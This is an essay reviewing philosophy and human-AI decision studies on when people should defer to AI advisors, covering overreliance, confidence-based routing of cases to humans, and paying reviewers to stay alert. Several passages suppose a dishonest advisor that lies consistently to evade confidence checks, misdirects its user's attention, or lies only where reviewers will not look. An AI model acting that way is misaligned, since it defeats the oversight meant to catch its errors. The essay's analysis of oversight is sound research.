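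Robert Howell (2014) imagined an app called Google Morals that gives the right answer to every moral question. A user who relied on it would act correctly, but Howell thinks she could lack the feelings and habits that make up a good character.

David Enoch replied in 2014 that this puts too much weight on the person deciding and too little on those the decision might harm. In his example, a man repeatedly supports his country's wars and later realizes they were unjust. His friend is better at recognizing unjust wars in advance. Enoch argues that if the man won't defer to his friend, he knowingly takes a greater risk of supporting the killing of innocent people, and that doing so for the sake of his own moral understanding would be self-indulgent.

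Enoch's argument is stronger when other people will bear the consequences and there is no time to learn. The engineer's customers have more at stake in the search than she has in working out its ethics for herself. She can also follow the advice now and keep thinking about it later. Hills and Howell have a better case about her own life, where understanding her reasons may be part of living well. They also have a better case about society as a whole if everyone used the same app.

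The example also suggests a partial answer to McGrath. The friend has a record, because his early judgements match what the other man later comes to believe. An AI could build a similar record by predicting what the engineer will think in a year. But an AI that talks to her every day can make its predictions come true by changing her mind. The record would be much stronger evidence if the AI sealed its predictions and stayed out of her deliberations.

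### Where moral intuitions come from

If evolution gave people some of their moral intuitions for reasons unrelated to the truth, an advisor might have grounds to dismiss them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what such debunking arguments mean for AI. In their example, a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured values that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

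The most ambitious version would debunk every human value. That wouldn't help the advisor win the disagreement, because any standard the advisor used to correct the engineer would also come from human values. More limited versions target particular attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than animals. Dale and Saad consider whether people are biased against digital minds only because of the opportunities for cooperation their ancestors had. If so, that would undermine a gut feeling that the creatures in Dai's game don't count.

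Even so, Dale and Saad want AIs to err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments. Mishandling the arguments could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, although handling them well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. For example, developers might teach an AI to reject prejudice against other species on the grounds that such prejudice grew out of tribal instincts. The AI might then reject people's special concern for their friends and families, which may have similar origins. If an AI changes its values too little, people can correct it later, provided it lets them.

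They doubt that developers could keep the arguments secret. A capable AI would probably find them online. It might also notice that someone had removed them from its training data, and conclude that people would do this only if the arguments justified a change in its values. Splitting the philosophical question among many copies of a model, as in amplification, is also unlikely to work well, because its parts depend on one another.

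Dale and Saad would instead give power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. One member might care only about consequences, another about duties, and another might follow common sense. To test the parliament, developers could show the members fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person didn't exist. If they all voted yes, the developers would know that it was unsafe.

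The case for existing values here rests on how bad mistakes could be, so it holds even if the intuitions behind those values are unreliable. It also depends on waiting being safer than acting. Dale and Saad acknowledge that waiting is not safer in combat or on a highway, and it may not be for the engineer under attack. If digital minds were already suffering in large numbers, waiting would also be harmful. Greenblatt and Stastny, who would leave long-run questions of value to humans, similarly assume that those questions can wait.

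### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already have to decide what a model should do when it disagrees with a user about her own life. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy, though it can say that it disagrees. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to consider whether they would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. This test is a mild version of Railton's idea, but it guides how Claude helps and doesn't entitle Claude to overrule anyone.

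Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model that thinks a user's plan is misguided can briefly express concern or suggest an alternative, while recognising that the choice is hers. It should be more direct about clear factual errors. If someone wants to put her life savings into an investment because it is "guaranteed" to double every month, the model should tell her that no investment is guaranteed and that she could lose a great deal, before offering further help. Part of the reason, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that OpenAI values people's autonomy and doesn't want its models to settle moral questions for everyone. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include new guidance on false premises and on teenagers, but nothing that takes this choice away from adult users.

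Neither company leaves everything to the user. OpenAI doesn't allow its models to encourage self-harm, and Anthropic requires Claude to direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk. But if the engineer decides to leave her job to look after her father, and the model predicts she will regret it, both companies want it to tell her so, leave the decision to her, and help her carry it out.

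Claude may reach unusual conclusions about ethics, but Anthropic also wants it to keep a very strong default toward acting conventionally. If an argument leads Claude into serious conflict with basic values that most people share, it should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing the argument seems. This is close to Slepnev's view, but it relies on widely shared human values instead of a gut feeling. It has the weakness that Dai identified, because most people have no settled values about saved games and copied minds.

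The rules about users' own lives don't cover searching the customers' messages. The engineer is the user, but the search would invade the privacy of 40,000 other people. Her autonomy is a reason to let her take risks with her own life, but it doesn't give her special authority over other people's lives.

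## What people do when AI advice contradicts them

A rule that leaves the decision to a person protects her only if she rejects bad advice and accepts good advice. *Overreliance* is following wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. No default prevents either. If the engineer's company lets her veto any configuration change, she may approve them all without looking. If it tells her to follow the advisor unless she can point to a fault, she may find faults that aren't there.

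Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (cited in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias*, 2026). The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the situation of a person with a more capable advisor.

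### Looking for mistakes and not finding them

In a more hopeful early experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people discuss difficult questions with a language model before answering them. The participants did better than either the model alone or people working without it, and Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues examined the conversations and found that on factual questions, longer ones tended to end in worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have needed more discussion. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. Suppose someone knows 40 answers out of 100, and the model is right about three-quarters of the other 60. She will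 get 40 + 45 = 85 right without noticing any flaws in the model's reasoning. Her advantage over the model alone shrinks as models become able to answer the questions she can.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. Then they saw the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

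Participants who saw GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers and did no research would have done about as well as either group.

The research had some effect, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. On average, though, they finished their research more confident in its answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

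Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds nothing. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five. Finding no problem should then raise the chance to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%

A layperson who researches surgery for 20 minutes probably won't recognise a mistake in an AI's advice. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

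This result favours the advisor over a principal who does her own research in a field she doesn't know. It is less of a problem for Wyeth and Demski, whose principal would have rejected any advice she couldn't verify. The participants couldn't do this, because they had to estimate which of two answers was right.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

People don't have to check every AI verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and asked people only when it wasn't.

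Jain and colleagues compared how well people and an AI fact-checker could tell whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI, which could search the web, judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or lower, they used the people's vote instead.

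This happened with 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the people on 71.3%, so switching to the people's answers raised accuracy on these sentences by 10.8 points. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. The best was to show them the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly worse when it was wrong. With the evidence alone and a majority vote, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy.

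As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) arrive at much the same rule in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They would automate the cases where the AI is confident and send the rest to people along with the AI's prediction, although they found that showing people the prediction added almost no benefit.

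These results support setting the default separately for each kind of case, as Herrmann and colleagues suggest. But the rule works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A dishonest advisor could tell the same lie in all 50 runs, and the rule would then never send the case to a person.

Jain also led a 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), in which the rule worked much less well. The study used questions from nine sources, including science problems, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. One source was left out of the tests of the rule because the AI was almost always right on it. On the rest, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Sending doubtful cases to people raised accuracy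 to 69.3%, about four more right answers out of 952.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on almost 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people were right and the AI was wrong. Confidence was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones when the task was detecting deception.

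On 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. In the fact-checking task, by contrast, people had done better than the AI on the doubtful cases. People's accuracy rose to 38.3% when Xu and colleagues showed them the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, a lead over the AI of less than one question out of 122.

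The improvement came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. They also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Most of this evidence favours the advisor, since people contributed little that the AI didn't already have. Deception may be an exception, because people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Weighing both judgements could help there if developers found a better signal than confidence for which one to trust. The raters were also laypeople, and specialists might have added more.

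### Giving way and holding firm

Recchia's participants mostly had no opinion of their own about Lojban. People who do have an opinion behave quite differently.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, doctors looked for lesions during colonoscopies, and laypeople tried to spot deepfakes or predict whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people changed their minds only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

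In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person about 34 times and was right in 21 of them. Someone who always gave way would have got those 21 right. The people in these datasets got about

21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80 ≈ 17.5

Participants accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they held firm so often that this ability didn't make up for the good advice they rejected. Agarwal and colleagues also found underreliance, and attribute it more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to distrust of the AI. In these studies, the track-record argument favours deferring.

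The best evidence for the principal's intuition comes from a small experiment. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked on two prediction tasks with an AI's help. The researchers used "intuition" broadly, to include whatever knowledge and rules of thumb people brought with them. They found three ways in which people used it to overrule the AI:

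- They felt strongly that the answer was something else.
- They saw that the AI's explanation relied on the wrong things, as the engineer might if her advisor's case rested on a machine she had unplugged months ago.
- They knew of a limitation that made the AI unreliable in this case, such as missing information.

The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. They did so more often when it showed how much each feature of a case had contributed to its prediction, and less often when it showed two similar past cases, each with its prediction and the true answer. With these examples, people also did better than either they or the AI did alone. The examples could reveal the AI's mistakes on similar cases, and they interfered less with people's own thinking.

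So intuition can catch an AI's mistakes if people have something to apply it to. But most of the 26 participants often used machine learning tools or were experts in them, and the sample is too small to show how large the effect is. The same three routes can also lead someone to overrule an AI that is right, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied.

### The teachers and the harsh grade

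An expert may let an AI's mistake stand even when she can easily see it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's answers to a five-part exercise, with each part marked right or wrong. They also showed a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and told some teachers it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each teacher graded one of two versions. In the harsh version, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one part was right, so the fair grade was 2.

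In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference. The effect of a harsh AI grade was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology.

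Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* is that when the AI is "being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the teachers rated the grader only after they had given their own grade, and even when the AI graded harshly, they rated its ability below a colleague's on average.

The teachers had the list in front of them and could work out the fair grade in seconds, so the experiment measures deference more than the ability to find mistakes. It suggests that being able to check the advice isn't enough to keep a principal safe, because she also has to act on what she finds. Still, 0.3 points is a small effect on a ten-point scale, and most of the remaining error also appeared when the suggestion came from a colleague.

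### Whom people would ask and whom they would let act

When a disagreement is about values, researchers can see which advisors people prefer, but they can't score people's choices as right or wrong. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in Britain and the United States complete a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisors' replies to each of eight everyday dilemmas.

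One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Suppose someone cares more about her friends than about achievement. The first advisor tells her to go because being there shows that she cares. The second tells her to go because it will be good for her reputation, which is the right advice for the wrong reason. The third tells her to stay home because she will be a better friend in the long run if she doesn't overextend herself.

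Park and colleagues asked people which advisor they would consult about a similar decision. People chose the third type 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. They seem to have welcomed an advisor that contradicted them as long as it argued from their own values. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some people may already have agreed with the third advisor.

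The preference faded when people chose advisors for new tasks, such as handling a conflict or screening job applicants. They also refused to use any advisor 12% of the time when it would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. People whose values were most lopsided were the most likely to refuse advice and drafts.

The study found that many users would listen to an AI advisor but not let it decide, even if it shared both their conclusions and their reasons. This supports people who want to keep the final say, but only as evidence of what users want. The results don't show whether those who refused would have made better decisions than the AI.

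### Paying someone to stay alert

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argued that as an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate someone to check its work. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a company pays a reviewer a fixed amount, R, for each correct result. Checking one of the AI's answers takes effort worth 1 dollar to her and catches any mistake. If she doesn't check, she still earns R whenever the AI is right. Checking therefore increases her chance of earning R only by p, the AI's error rate, and it is worth her while only if

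R × p ≥ 1

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the company has to pay her at least $10 for each result. At an error rate of 1% it has to pay $100, and at 0.1% it has to pay $1,000.

As mistakes become rarer, checking becomes less valuable, but the pay needed to get people to check rises so fast that companies will give up on checks worth making. At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes $1 of effort is worthwhile if a mistake would cost the company more than $100. If the company has to pay $100 per result to get that check, it gains only if a mistake would cost more than $10,000.

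Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond this simple contract. A bonus for high overall accuracy, for example, might slow the rise in pay. But if pay depends only on the accuracy of the results, it must still grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the company can't fine them for mistakes they miss. Real engineers also take pride in their work and fear losing their jobs, so they won't all stop checking as soon as the pay no longer makes up for the effort.

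There is some evidence that people check an AI's advice less when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with an AI's recommendations. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical.

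Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, lists some ways companies may respond to the paradox. They may put off adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people attentive. A better option, where it exists, is an AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know which work to check.

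Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes. If the company gives the reviewer a wrong AI answer in 5% of tasks and pays her a $20 bonus for each one she corrects, checking a task is worth 0.05 × $20 = $1 to her, however reliable the AI is. The company pays about $1 per task in bonuses instead of $100. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones. The company also has to know the right answers to the planted tasks, and it can't plant a kind of deception that nobody has thought of yet.

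The paradox makes a person's veto a less reliable safeguard against rare disasters, because she has least reason to look for rare mistakes. It also supports Clymer's argument that human oversight may contribute little by the time anyone considers giving it up. This doesn't show that the AI deserves trust, though, since it may only mean that nobody is checking the AI's advice.

### Comparing the remedies

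Deliberately adding mistakes to the AI's advice keeps people checking it. Other remedies change what people see or when they see it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of these remedies.

| Remedy | Compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | No help | +8 | +2.5, may be chance |
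| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | No help | about +14 | a significant loss |
| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | No help | +17 | +5, may be chance |
| Separate answers and a tiebreaker (Berger and colleagues) | Ordinary AI advice | +10 | −12 |

None of the four clearly helped people when the AI was wrong, which is when a principal most needs help.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which overreliance on AI fell when people had to commit to a decision before seeing its advice. But Recchia's participants recorded their estimates first and still became more confident in wrong answers, while the people in Berger's datasets held on to their first answers too firmly. Writing down an answer first seems to make people more likely to keep it, which is useful to an engineer who knows her network but does little for a layperson guessing about surgery.

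In Jain's experiments, people relied too much on an AI's verdict when it was shown with a confidence score, even when they saw nothing else from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI looked confident. Using a confidence score to decide which cases people see seems more useful to developers than showing people the score.

**Directing attention without giving an answer.** Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, play full games. At some critical moments, a chess program either showed them the best move or only told them that the moment was important. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but afterwards the players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. After an alert, they thought harder and played better in the moves that followed.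 The alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players got less.

This kind of alert would suit the engineer if her advisor told her which two or three settings to check and let her decide what was wrong with them. She would need time to check them, and a dishonest advisor could direct her to the wrong ones.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. They calculated that this would have beaten ordinary AI advice in all ten existing datasets, by 4.45 points overall, though nobody ran the procedure live in any of them. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

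The method is in effect a majority vote of three, so whether it beats simply following the AI depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the two people. If the engineer and her colleague are each right 70% of the time, the advisor is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time, which is worse than always following the advisor. If the engineer instead saw the same advisor's advice and responded to it as people did in Berger's data, she would be right about 78% of the time. With an advisor that is right only 77% of the time, as the AIs in those datasets were, the majority would be right 81% of the time, which is better than always following the advisor.

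Separate answers are therefore a good way to weigh two judgements that are about equally reliable, but they don't reliably catch an AI's rare mistakes. In Berger's data, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too.

In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could chat with a model before answering. They were right 69% of the time if they only chatted and 73% if they first read the model's arguments for both answers, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that reading both sides improved accuracy where the model was wrong. This one-turn debate gives some support to the idea that a principal should hear the case against the advice. However, Jain and colleagues found no such benefit when they showed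 raters the case for each verdict.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who had received a warning later said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. But noticing that an AI makes mistakes is easier than knowing which of its answers are wrong.

### From short tasks to high stakes

Many of the participants were laypeople working online on questions outside their field. The engineer knows her network and could lose her job if it fails, so she should catch more than Recchia's freelancers did. But expertise doesn't protect people completely. The teachers were professionals judging the kind of work they grade every week, and the dermatologists in Berger's data would also have done better with separate answers than with advice.

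The AIs in these experiments also made far more mistakes than most companies would accept in a system that runs a network. GPT-4 got a quarter of the questions wrong in Recchia's experiment, and GPT-5-mini got almost a third wrong in the follow-up to Jain's. People who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to keep checking. If Bastani and Cachon are right, an engineer whose advisor is wrong once in a thousand changes will probably pay less attention than these participants did, unless her fear of a disaster keeps her careful.

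People also change with practice, as Jain's raters did within a single project. An hour-long experiment can't show whether, over a year, the engineer will get better at spotting her advisor's mistakes or forget how to work without it.

The largest gap in these studies is that none tested an AI that had learned what its reader would overlook and lied only there. The wrong answers were mostly ordinary mistakes or ones the experimenters planted. People who miss a quarter or more of an AI's honest mistakes would presumably miss a larger share of its lies, so these figures are probably too optimistic for someone with a dishonest advisor.

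The engineer's company could learn more about how she responds to the advisor by testing her in her own work. Every week or so, it could have the advisor recommend a bad change on a test network, without telling her which recommendations were bad, and record how often she refused them. It would also have to record how often she refused good changes, since she could pass the first test by refusing everything.
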